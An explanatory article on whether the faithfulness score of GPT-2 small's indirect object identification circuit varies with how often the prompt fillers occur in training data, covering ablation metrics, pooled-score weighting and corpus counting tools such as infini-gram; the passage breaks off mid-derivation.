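# Does a language model circuit's faithfulness depend on how often its fillers appear in training data?

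## Templates, fillers and circuit faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. Most language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a score called a logit. A transformer's main parts are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position. A circuit is a subset of these parts, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular task. They usually test the claim on many prompts generated from a few sentence frames and a short word list, and report one average over all the prompts.

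### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a circuit of this kind in GPT-2 small for a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause. Her name has occurred once so far, while the name of the clause's subject, John, has occurred twice.

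The prompts came from 15 templates. A template is a fixed sentence frame with slots, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", and the words that go into the slots are its fillers. B stands for the subject and A for the name the model has to predict. Each template has a BABA version, as in this example, and an ABBA version, which swaps the first two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every filler had to be a single token because their analysis averages a component's activity at the same position across many prompts, and a two-token name would have shifted the rest of the sentence to later positions.

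The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which are central. Duplicate Token Heads are active at the second "John" and detect that this name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it shifts the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", into the output. In effect, the circuit finds the names, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name.

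It helps to picture the model as a graph. The nodes are its components, and an edge is a connection by which one component reads what another has written. To test a circuit, researchers run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value in order to remove the information it carries, and the replacement value can come from several places:

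- Zero ablation puts in zeros. This is simple, but later components may depend on a typical non-zero input.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts.
- Resample ablation puts in the activation from a run on a different, corrupted prompt.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, with reference prompts that fill the same templates with three different names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and nothing in the sentence singles out an answer. The average over these prompts still contains what they have in common, such as the template's grammar and the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit does not have to supply it. If every name on the list is familiar, the average also contains whatever familiar names have in common.

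The score rests on the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct name minus its logit for the other name in the sentence. Over 100,000 prompts the full model, meaning the unaltered GPT-2 small, had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. The circuit alone fell 0.46 short of that mean. Faithfulness is the general word for how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, and the usual measure of it for this task is a ratio:

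$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,C(x)_{\text{correct}} - C(x)_{\text{incorrect}}\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,M(x)_{\text{correct}} - M(x)_{\text{incorrect}}\,]}$$

Here *M* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the expectation is the mean over prompts *x*. For the IOI circuit this gives 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. Some researchers instead use KL divergence, which compares the complete next-token probability distributions of *M* and *C* and is zero when they are identical. Others use accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the correct answer.

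These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which ablation method produced them. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same IOI circuit by ablating edges instead of nodes, at the token positions specified in the original account. The median percentage of the logit difference recovered rose well above 100%.

### Does one score hold for every name?

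The 87% score pools all prompts, so it doesn't show whether the ratio is similar for common and rare names. A researcher could test this by sorting the 100 names by how often each occurs in GPT-2's training data, splitting them into a few frequency bands, and computing the ratio for each band. Miller and colleagues found that the ratio varies widely from one prompt to the next, but they compared name orders, not name frequencies.

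*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit faithful on a set of prompts if its accuracy is no more than a small tolerance below the full model's. It infers in an appendix that the circuit is also faithful, within the same tolerance, on any subset of those prompts. This does not follow, because the accuracy is an average over the whole set. If the full model answers every prompt correctly and the circuit answers 95% correctly, the circuit passes with a tolerance of five percentage points, even if the 5% it gets wrong are exactly the prompts with rare names. The inference is valid under a stronger condition introduced later in the appendix, which limits how far the ablation may shift the logits on each prompt. But average accuracy cannot establish that this condition holds.

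In at least one documented case, a model's accuracy on IOI prompts varied greatly with the filler. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight possible objects, and the model produced the right name in 79.7% of the prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. When they regenerated the prompts with five random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%.

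Their scoring was stricter than that of Wang and colleagues, since the first word the model produced had to be the right name. A continuation like "gave the keys to the neighbour" would count as a failure even if the model ranked Mary above John, so the 79.7% is not comparable with the earlier 99.3%. The case also isn't evidence about frequency, since "keys" is not a rare word, and it concerns the full model, not a circuit. Still, an unremarkable average hid a gap of more than 80 points between words that IOI studies treat as interchangeable.

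### Four quantities that frequency could change

"Does frequency matter to the circuit?" is ambiguous, because at least four different quantities could vary with the frequency of the fillers:

- the full model's accuracy on the task;
- the effect size of a component or edge, meaning the absolute change in output when a researcher ablates it;
- the faithfulness of one fixed circuit;
- the set of edges that an automated discovery method selects when it runs on prompts from one frequency band.

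A hypothetical example shows how they can differ. In it, a discovery method keeps an edge only if removing it lowers the mean logit difference by at least 0.5. The table compares one edge and one fixed circuit across common names and two hypothetical kinds of rare names. For the first kind, the model uses the same mechanism as for common names, but at half the strength. For the second, it reaches the same answers mostly through components outside the circuit.

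| | Common names | Rare names, same mechanism at half strength | Rare names, different mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's accuracy | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Full model's mean logit difference | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Circuit's mean logit difference | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness (ratio of logit differences) | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Effect size of the edge | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Does the method select the edge? | yes | no | no |

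Accuracy is the same in all three columns, since halving a logit difference cannot change its sign. In the middle column, the effect size has halved and the edge has dropped out of the selection. A researcher who compared only the selected edges would conclude that rare names have a separate circuit, although the same components account for the same share of the logit difference. The edge also drops out in the right-hand column, but there the conclusion would be correct. Only the fixed circuit's faithfulness distinguishes the two cases, and the result depends on how faithfulness is measured. The absolute gap between circuit and full model is smaller for the half-strength names than for the common ones (0.2 against 0.4), which makes the circuit look more faithful on them, while the ratio is identical.

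In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits separately from rare-word and common-word prompts. They found that the circuits had different edges but still worked on each other's prompts.

### A general rule or stored associations

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit copies the name that is not repeated, a procedure that depends only on the names' roles. If GPT-2 small does the task this way, it should succeed with any name, including one that hardly ever occurred in training. Alternatively, its success may depend on stored associations for particular names. "Mary" and "John" are very common in English text, and training could have fitted the weights to these and other familiar names one by one, without producing a general rule for copying names. In that case, the model should fail on rare names.

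Much of a circuit's value depends on whether it implements a rule over roles or a collection of name-specific associations. Wang and colleagues list predicting behaviour outside the tested distribution among the benefits of understanding mechanisms, and only the rule supports predictions about names that nobody has tested.

Transformers can use different components to copy from the prompt and to recall memorised associations, at least when they are trained to do both. As a check on their method, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with two cues. With one cue, the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query in the prompt. With the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised mapping between tokens. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that the two behaviours relied on different groups of components.

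Some evidence suggests that the IOI circuit follows a general rule. Its Duplicate Token Heads also attend to earlier occurrences of a token in sequences of random tokens, so their matching is not limited to familiar names. The Name Mover Heads also copy well. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. However, this copy score is pooled across names, so it could hide differences between common and rare ones.

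A further experiment bears on the question more directly. The S-Inhibition Heads transmit two signals about the repeated subject, one for the position of its first mention and one for the identity of the token. By substituting the heads' outputs from altered prompts, Wang and colleagues could reverse either signal, or replace the identity signal with that of an unrelated name. The resulting logit differences followed the approximation

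$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each *S* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *S*<sub>tok</sub> is 0 for an unrelated name. The larger term depends on where the subject stands and is indifferent to what it is called, as a rule over roles would require. The smaller term does depend on the name. That is not yet a stored association, since a general matching procedure also has to represent what it matches, but it is a place where a poorly learned name could weaken the result.

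This suggests a possibility between the two accounts, in which a model has a fully general rule but does badly on rare names because the rule receives poor input. The rule's first step is to recognise certain tokens as names, which a model has to learn for each name from the examples in its training data. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, found that infrequent first names have internal representations that change less from one context to another, in GPT-2 and three other models. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its representations across contexts was as low as −0.763. (A later correction, Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew a separate result about similarity between layers.) A representation that varies little with context might carry less information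 about the name's role in the sentence, but this is conjecture, since the work predates the IOI circuit. If it is right, the full model and the circuit should both do worse on rare names, as in the middle column of the table, and a drop in the full model's accuracy would not show that the rule is absent.

Testing on a short list of common single-token names cannot distinguish between these accounts, because they all predict a high score on it. Adding more prompts does not help either. With 100 names and two names per prompt, each name occurs in roughly 2,000 of the 100,000 prompts, and another 100,000 would only measure the same names more precisely.

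The single-token requirement also pushes the list towards common names. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent character sequences, so a name generally becomes one token because it is frequent. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, note that the number of tokens in a first name generally correlates with its frequency in text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked 497,583 first names against 12 tokenizers and found that only 23,095 were a single token in at least one, and 4,052 in all 12. In a subset with richer records, a one-standard-deviation increase in the log of a name's count was associated with 2.94 times the odds of being a single token in at least one tokenizer, after adjustment for length and demographic group.

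Even so, 4,052 names are far more than 100, and some may be more common than others. A researcher could keep every filler at one token and still compare frequent names with less frequent ones. However, Nayeem and Rafiei used counts from Florida's voter register, and the number of voters called Mary is only a rough guide to how often the word appeared in a model's training data.

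## Counting how often a filler occurs in training data

A count from the training corpus itself is a better guide than a voter register, but it requires a public corpus and a decision about what to count. There are four main options:

- A token count is the number of times one entry of a tokenizer's vocabulary occurs. GPT-2's tokenizer has one token for "Mary" after a space and another for "Mary" without one, and each has its own count.
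- A string count is the number of times an exact sequence occurs, however many tokens it takes up, as with "University of Washington".
- A co-occurrence count is the number of times two terms appear together within a stated window or document.
- An entity count is the number of documents that mention a particular person, place or thing. It relies on an entity linker, a program that decides what each mention refers to, so that pages about the US capital and pages about the first president don't both count towards the same "Washington".

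Which of these is suitable depends on the slot:

| Slot | Example | Suitable count |
|---|---|---|
| Word to copy from earlier in the prompt | "keys" | Token count, in the form the prompt uses |
| Name | "Mary" | String count, corrected for uses that are not names |
| Operand | 23 in "23 times 18" | Count of the number, and its co-occurrences with the other operand and with the answer |
| Subject with its object | "France" and "Paris" | Co-occurrence count, or documents linked to both entities |

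To copy a word, a model has to recognise the token, and every occurrence in training helps it learn to do so. To recall that Paris is the capital of France, it needs text that connects the two, and "Paris" can appear often without much text of that kind. Arithmetic could depend on how often numbers appear individually or together, since a model may have memorised that 23 times 18 is 414. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, therefore counted occurrences of the first operand alone, of both operands together, and of the first operand with the answer. They split the text of the Pile, a public training corpus, at white space and counted every integer with fewer than seven digits. Two terms co-occurred if they appeared within five words of each other, in either order.

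Counting co-occurrences across a whole document uses a much wider window, which can inflate the counts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared document-level co-occurrence counts with counts from the batches used in training. The correlation was 0.99, but the document-level counts were slightly too high (the slope was 0.94), because many documents are longer than the sequences a model processes at once. If a document mentions France at the top and Paris 5,000 words later, the two mentions may never have appeared in the same training sequence.

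### How infini-gram counts a string

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, and a table of precomputed counts quickly becomes too large to manage. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Infini-gram* that a table of all five-token strings in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 TB. Their search engine, infini-gram, sorts the corpus once and can then look up a string of any length, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

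It sorts the corpus by suffix. A suffix is all the text from one position to the end, so a corpus of ten tokens has ten suffixes. Take this one:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mary | met | John | and | Mary | thanked | John | and | Mary | left |

In alphabetical order, its suffixes are:

| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
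|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | and Mary left |
| 1 | 3 | and Mary thanked … |
| 2 | 6 | John and Mary left |
| 3 | 2 | John and Mary thanked … |
| 4 | 9 | left |
| 5 | 8 | Mary left |
| 6 | 0 | Mary met … |
| 7 | 4 | Mary thanked … |
| 8 | 1 | met John … |
| 9 | 5 | thanked John … |

The middle column (7, 3, 6, 2, 9, 8, 0, 4, 1, 5) is the suffix array. Infini-gram stores only these positions and the text. It works the same way as this example, except that it sorts by the tokens' ID numbers instead of alphabetically.

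All suffixes that begin with the same string are now next to each other, so a count only requires the two ends of the block. Infini-gram finds each end by binary search, which checks the middle of the remaining range and discards the half that cannot contain the answer. For "Mary" it works like this:

1. The first search finds the lowest rank whose suffix does not come before "Mary". It checks rank 5 ("Mary left"), which is late enough, and then ranks 2 ("John and Mary left") and 4 ("left"), which are both too early. The block therefore starts at rank 5.
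2. The second search finds the lowest rank beyond the block. It checks rank 5, which is still inside, rank 8 ("met John"), which is outside, and rank 7 ("Mary thanked"), which is inside. The block therefore ends just before rank 8.
3. The count is the difference between the two results, 8 − 5 = 3.

For "John and Mary", the searches give ranks 2 and 4, so the count is 2. For "John left", which never occurs, both searches end at rank 4, so the count is 0.

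Each search here took three steps. Doubling the corpus adds only one step, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40. In each step, infini-gram reads an entry of the suffix array and then the text at that position. The two searches share most of their reads, and a count takes about 80 disk reads in total, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by infini-gram's developer. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a count in the Pile took 7 milliseconds on average for a single token and 13 or 14 for strings of two to 1,000 tokens. In RedPajama, which is almost four times as large, the times were 9 and 18 to 20 milliseconds.

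The index uses seven bytes per token. Two bytes hold the token itself, which allows a vocabulary of up to about 65,000 entries, and five hold the corresponding entry of the suffix array. Liu and colleagues indexed four corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4), which total 5 trillion tokens and take about 35 TB to index. Adding the counts from separate indexes gives the count for the combined corpus. But this total is a poor measure of how often a filler occurs in any one model's training data, because the combined corpus doesn't match any model's training data and includes some pages more than once. For example, RedPajama's C4 portion has 364,868,892 documents, exactly as many as C4 itself.

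Infini-gram can also count co-occurrences, though less precisely. According to its *API Endpoint* documentation, two terms co-occur by default if at most 100 tokens separate them, and users can raise this limit to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the count from a random subset of 50,000 documents. This estimate can be far off for a rare combination of common words. Suppose a word occurs in 5 million documents and the second word is close to it in 100 of them. The subset is 1% of the documents, so it should contain about one of the 100, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. The documentation gives "birds AND oil" as a query that might return zero. The response includes a flag for approximate counts, which researchers should keep with the data.

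### Other tools for searching a corpus

*What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD; Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is older than infini-gram and works differently, combining two standard methods. For statistics on a whole corpus, it divides the text among many processors, counts in each part and adds up the results. When there are too many different strings to keep in memory, as with ten-token strings, it stores short codes in their place, so two strings may share a code and have their counts merged. For individual queries, it uses an Elasticsearch index, which lists the documents containing each word and so is convenient for document counts and combinations of terms. WIMBD covers ten corpora, including the Pile, C4, RedPajama and OpenWebText, and users can add others.

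*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) needs much less storage because it replaces the suffix array with an FM-index, a structure that biologists often use to search DNA sequences. The FM-index keeps the text in a rearranged and compressed form, along with every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and recovers the other entries as needed. The index is 44% of the size of the text, whereas an ordinary suffix array index is about six times its size. Searches are slower, though, and long queries take longer because the FM-index matches them one character at a time, starting from the end. Strings of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 characters took 25 seconds in the largest corpus.

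Xu and colleagues had indexed 46 TB of text when they first described infini-gram mini, and the conference version of their paper, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), reported 83 TB. As of July 2026, the tool's *API Endpoint* documentation listed the Pile, the web corpus DCLM-baseline, and seven monthly snapshots of Common Crawl from January to July 2025. Common Crawl is a public web archive from which developers draw much of their training text.

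*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's output instead of a query. It uses an infini-gram index to find the longest passages of a response that also occur word for word in the model's training data, which took 4.46 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens. It shows at most ten documents per passage, so it isn't a counting tool, but it helps a researcher see the contexts in which a filler occurred. The contexts matter because exact matching ignores meaning. In an example from *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, the words "has been involved in philanthropy" describe Celine Dion in the response but someone else in the matching training document.

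Exact matching also fails when only the fillers change. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) introduces a newer tool that traces generated code to its source, and compares it with OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better on passages of seven tokens, but on passages of more than 15 tokens it trailed by 30 to 45 percentage points in mean reciprocal rank, a measure of how near the top of the results the true source appears, because each new name interrupts the match. For the same reason, exact search can count "Mary gave a drink to John" but not every sentence of that form with other names. The newer tool is designed for code, and infini-gram and WIMBD remain the more natural choices for counting fillers.

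### Matching models to corpora

A count is only as relevant as the match between the corpus and the model's training data. For some models the match is exact:

| Model | Training data | Where a researcher can count |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | The Pile, public | infini-gram, infini-gram mini, WIMBD |
| T5 | C4, public | infini-gram, WIMBD |
| OLMo 2 Instruct (13B, 32B) | Public at every stage | infini-gram |
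| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Public at every stage | Own index of the downloaded data |
| LLaMA (first version) | Not released | RedPajama as a substitute, in infini-gram or WIMBD |
| GPT-2 | WebText, not released | OpenWebText as a substitute, in WIMBD or an own index |

Pythia is a natural choice for studying frequency, and Makou and colleagues built their frequency bands from counts in the Pile. But some Pythia models were trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, and ordinary Pile counts are too high for those models.

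As of June 2026, infini-gram offered 13 indexes. Three covered the full training data of an OLMo 2 or OLMoE model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), but there was none for Olmo 3. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the announcement of that model family, the data from every stage are public. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) links to nine datasets for Olmo 3.1, the largest of which has a name that gives its size as 5.5 trillion tokens. At seven bytes per token, an index for that dataset alone would take up close to 40 TB, more than most academic groups can manage. Existing indexes can also be withdrawn. Infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) announced that the service would retire its index for version 1.6 of Dolma, nine days after version 1.7 became available. A published count should therefore name the index and the date of the query.

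Raw counts from different corpora have to be converted to rates before they can be compared, and a rate depends on how the tool divides text into tokens. The Pile has 286 billion tokens by the method of Elazar and colleagues and 383 billion by the Llama-2 tokenizer that infini-gram uses for it. Pythia has a different tokenizer, so infini-gram's full Pile index can't provide counts of Pythia's tokens. A researcher has to run Pythia's tokenizer over the Pile and count the results.

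### What a substitute corpus can support

The IOI circuit is in GPT-2 small, which was trained on WebText, a corpus OpenAI never released. OpenAI said it built WebText from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes), and outside researchers tried to reproduce it the same way as OpenWebText. OpenWebText has 8.0 million documents and 7.8 billion tokens by WIMBD's count, and Elazar and colleagues mark it as different from GPT-2's training data.

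Only OpenAI could measure how well counts in OpenWebText agree with counts in WebText. The correlation of 0.99 in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* compares two ways of counting one model's training data, so it offers no support for substitutes. (That work also tries to predict frequency from a model's internals, which would make a corpus unnecessary.)

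The documentation of the two infini-gram services uses the same example string, "University of Washington", so its frequency can be compared across corpora. Infini-gram mini finds it 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline and 893,632 times in the January 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, or 192 and 98 times per gigabyte of text. Infini-gram finds it 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, or 1.70 times per million tokens, compared with 0.74 for DCLM-baseline. RedPajama has a lower count than DCLM-baseline but more than twice the rate, perhaps because it contains many scientific papers. This is only one string, and an academic one, but it suggests that a rate can easily differ by a factor of two between corpora that are all plausible samples of the web.

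An error of a factor of two in either direction is harmless if the rare and common fillers are far enough apart in frequency. For example, it will not move a name from one group to the other if the common names are 100 times as frequent as the rare ones. OpenWebText should be good enough for such a coarse division, especially since it follows the recipe used for GPT-2's training data. It is much less suitable for fine bands, in which neighbouring names differ in frequency by only 50%, and it cannot support claims about how many times GPT-2 saw a name, such as "GPT-2 saw this name fewer than ten times".

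Chance also matters more for rare names. If a name is expected to occur ten times in a corpus, the actual count will often be anywhere from 7 to 13, even if its occurrences are independent. The spread will be wider in practice because a document that mentions a name once tends to repeat it. A larger substitute such as the Pile reduces this noise but is less like WebText. To deal with both problems, one can count names in two substitutes and keep only those that fall in the same band in both. Neither service's public list includes OpenWebText, but an index of it would be only about 55 GB, and universities and non-profit organisations can search it with the infini-gram Python package.

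### Common errors

Even with the right corpus, a count can differ from what the model was exposed to, most simply because of spaces and capitals. Names in IOI prompts follow a space, so the relevant GPT-2 token includes that space. Counting the token without it would mostly find names at the start of a line or after a quotation mark. The two infini-gram services also treat the same query differently. Infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" finds the word "a" after a space and not every letter a. Infini-gram mini matches characters, so a search for "Mark" also finds "Market" and "Markdown". Adding a space after the name excludes these, but it also excludes "Mark," and "Mark's". Infini-gram mini is also case-sensitive, so "MARK" needs its own query.

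Names that are also ordinary words cause larger errors. "Will you come?" adds to the count for "Will", as "Mark the date" does for "Mark". A researcher can correct for this by checking how many of a random sample of matches are names. If "Will" has 2 million matches and 30 of 100 sampled matches are names, the estimate is 600,000, give or take about 180,000, which is precise enough for coarse bands. Whether to use the corrected figure depends on the hypothesis, because every occurrence of the token helps the model recognise it, but only its use as a name helps the model learn that "Will" can be someone who receives a drink. Leaving such names out is safest.

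A name that the tokenizer splits into several pieces has no single token count. Suppose it splits "Marisela" into "Mar", "is" and "ela". "Mar" also occurs in many other words and as an abbreviation for March, so using its count would make a rare name look common. The string count avoids this problem, but the name still isn't comparable to a single-token name with the same count, because the model has to combine the pieces of "Marisela" before it can treat it as a name.

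Duplicated documents affect how a filler's count should be interpreted. Elazar and colleagues found that 139 million of the 210.6 million documents in the Pile belong to groups of exact duplicates, mainly because its makers deliberately included some sources more than once. These copies count as exposures for a model trained on the Pile, but they add no new contexts. The most frequent duplicate in the Pile has about 3,800 copies. If a page with that many copies used a rare name ten times, it would add 38,000 to the name's count, all from the same text. Reporting the number of distinct documents alongside the number of occurrences reveals such cases. If the model's developers removed duplicates before training, a count that includes them is wrong. For Olmo 3, infini-gram's developer reduced a web corpus from 10 trillion tokens to 8.5 trillion by removing repeated passages, as he describes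 in *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*.

Developers may also train on the same text more than once. *Dolma* (2024) mentions that StableLM 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens for two epochs (full passes), so the number of exposures to each filler is twice its count in the corpus. This doesn't affect frequency bands, since every filler's count doubles, but repeating only some sources does. If a developer trains on an encyclopedia three times and the rest of the corpus once, the names of historical figures become more frequent relative to the names of characters in fan fiction.

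The last error is to count only the pretraining data when the model had further training. According to Liu and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B Instruct had 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data, 34 billion of mid-training data and 1.6 billion of post-training data. The later stages are less than 1% of the total, which is negligible for "Mary" but may not be for a specialised string. In one example, the model solved a competition problem with the step "10 choose 4 equals 210", and OLMoTrace found that calculation word for word in the post-training data. Infini-gram has one index for this model's pretraining data and another for all stages, so a researcher can find the later occurrences by subtracting the first count from the second. The result will be somewhat too low, because the second index leaves out mid-training sources that had already appeared in pretraining. Later occurrences are harder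 to count for Olmo 3.1. Ai2 continued its reinforcement learning for 21 more days, with additional passes over the same problems, and during reinforcement learning a model also learns from answers it generates, which a count of the published datasets doesn't include.

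## How filler frequency enters an averaged circuit score

A pooled score, computed over all prompts at once, depends very little on some filler frequency bands. A band's influence on the score depends on what share of the prompts fall in it and how confident the full model is on those prompts.

### The weight of each band

Suppose that band *k* holds a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of the prompts, that the full model's mean logit difference there is *m*<sub>k</sub>, and that the circuit recovers a fraction *f*<sub>k</sub> of it. The circuit's own mean logit difference in the band is then *m*<sub>k</sub>*f*<sub>k</sub>. Averaging over all prompts multiplies each band's mean by its share, so the ratio of means is

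$$F = \frac{\sum_k p_k m_k f_k}{\sum_k p_k m_k} = \sum_k w_k f_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{p_k m_k}{\sum_j p_j m_j}$$

The pooled score *F* is a weighted average of the bands' scores, and bands in which the model is confident count for more. Here is an invented example:

| | Common fillers | Rare fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts (*p*) | 80% | 20% |
| Full model's mean logit difference (*m*) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
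| Fraction recovered by the circuit (*f*) | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Weight in the pooled score (*w*) | 94% | 6% |

The pooled score is (3.04 + 0.06) / (3.2 + 0.2) = 0.91. Averaging the per-prompt ratios instead weights each band by its share of the prompts and gives 0.82, assuming the ratio is constant within each band. Weighting the two bands equally gives 0.63.

The rare fillers can change the pooled score only slightly. It would be 0.89 if the circuit recovered nothing for them, and 0.95 if the circuit did as well on them as on the common fillers.

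Errors on common and rare fillers can also cancel in the pooled score. A circuit recovers more than 100% of the logit difference when the ablation removes components that lower it. If the circuit in the example recovered 105% for common fillers and 20% for rare ones, the pooled score would be (3.36 + 0.04) / 3.4, or 100%.

Comparisons between models are less safe still. Imagine a second model that is more confident about rare fillers, with a circuit that does better than the first model's in both bands:

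| | Common: *m* | Common: *f* | Rare: *m* | Rare: *f* | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4.0 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Second model | 4.0 | 0.97 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Both circuits are weak on rare fillers, but the second has the lower pooled score because its model's confidence gives those fillers 16% of the weight instead of 6%. This kind of reversal, called Simpson's paradox, cannot happen between two circuits for the same model on the same prompts, since the weights depend only on the prompts and the full model. Makou and colleagues had a related problem when they pooled circuits from five Pythia models. The share of edges common to all their frequency conditions correlated with circuit size at 0.96 in the pooled data, but at 0.01 on average within a single model.

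Other metrics weight the bands differently. Mean KL divergence weights each band by its share of the prompts, and errors cannot cancel because the divergence is never negative. Plain accuracy also weights bands by their share, but the ratio of the circuit's accuracy to the full model's gives more weight to bands where the full model is more accurate. On a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt, Makou and colleagues measured Pythia-70m's accuracy at 30.1% in their low-frequency band and 67.0% in their highest. If a pool had equal numbers of prompts from those two bands, the highest band would have 69% of the weight in this ratio.

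The shares of rare and common fillers in a dataset depend on how researchers draw them. For a control condition, Makou and colleagues sampled words in proportion to their training frequency from four bands of 703 words each. Each band spans roughly a 3.5-fold range of frequencies, so if the words are spread similarly within each band, about 72% of the sampled words would come from the highest band and 2% from the lowest. Drawing uniformly from a list avoids this skew, but in tasks with two fillers, few prompts may contain two rare ones. If 20 of the 100 names on an IOI list are rare, both names are rare in only 4% of the prompts, while 32% combine a rare name with a common one.

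### How much the IOI score varies

Miller and colleagues showed how much the IOI circuit's score depends on choices that may seem minor. They varied one part of the original evaluation at a time, including the rule that restricts each component to the token positions where the circuit needs it.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
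| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for node ablation |
| Ignore token positions, so that components outside the circuit are ablated everywhere and those inside it nowhere | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts in mean ablation | Higher |
| Average the per-prompt ratios instead of taking the ratio of means | Much higher |
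| Test only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Higher |

The first row shows the test that most closely matches how its authors described the circuit, as a set of edges at particular positions. In this test, the circuit alone typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, which counts against the circuit's faithfulness.

Averaging over the two name orders creates a small-scale version of the frequency problem. ABBA and BABA prompts contain the same words, but the circuit's recovery is systematically higher on BABA prompts, so a score averaged over both orders doesn't accurately describe either.

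Individual prompts differed much more. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. They argued that a good circuit's scores should also have low variance, since otherwise researchers may have selected components partly because very high and very low scores cancel out in the average.

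Two other circuits had similar problems. One, in a small four-layer model, completes variable names in the documentation of Python functions, and its probability for the correct answer varied widely between prompts. The other, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays, and its accuracy was much lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation.

Miller and colleagues did not sort the prompts by name frequency, so their results do not show whether the low scores, the high scores or the outliers come from prompts with rarer names. But the individual scores vary widely enough that a large frequency effect could go unnoticed in the pooled score.

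### When the full model is nearly undecided

Scores of tens of thousands of percent come from dividing by a full-model logit difference close to zero. If the circuit's logit difference is 3.0 on a prompt where the full model's is 0.01, the circuit recovers 30,000%. If the full model's is −0.01, the score is −30,000%, although the full model's logit difference has changed by only 0.02. Such prompts must exist in the IOI data, since GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 0.7% of prompts, which means its logit difference falls on both sides of zero.

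The instability begins well before the denominator reaches zero. Suppose the circuit's logit difference on prompt *i* is a fixed fraction *f* of the full model's, plus an error *e*<sub>i</sub>. The ratio for that prompt is then

$$r_i = f + \frac{e_i}{m_i}$$

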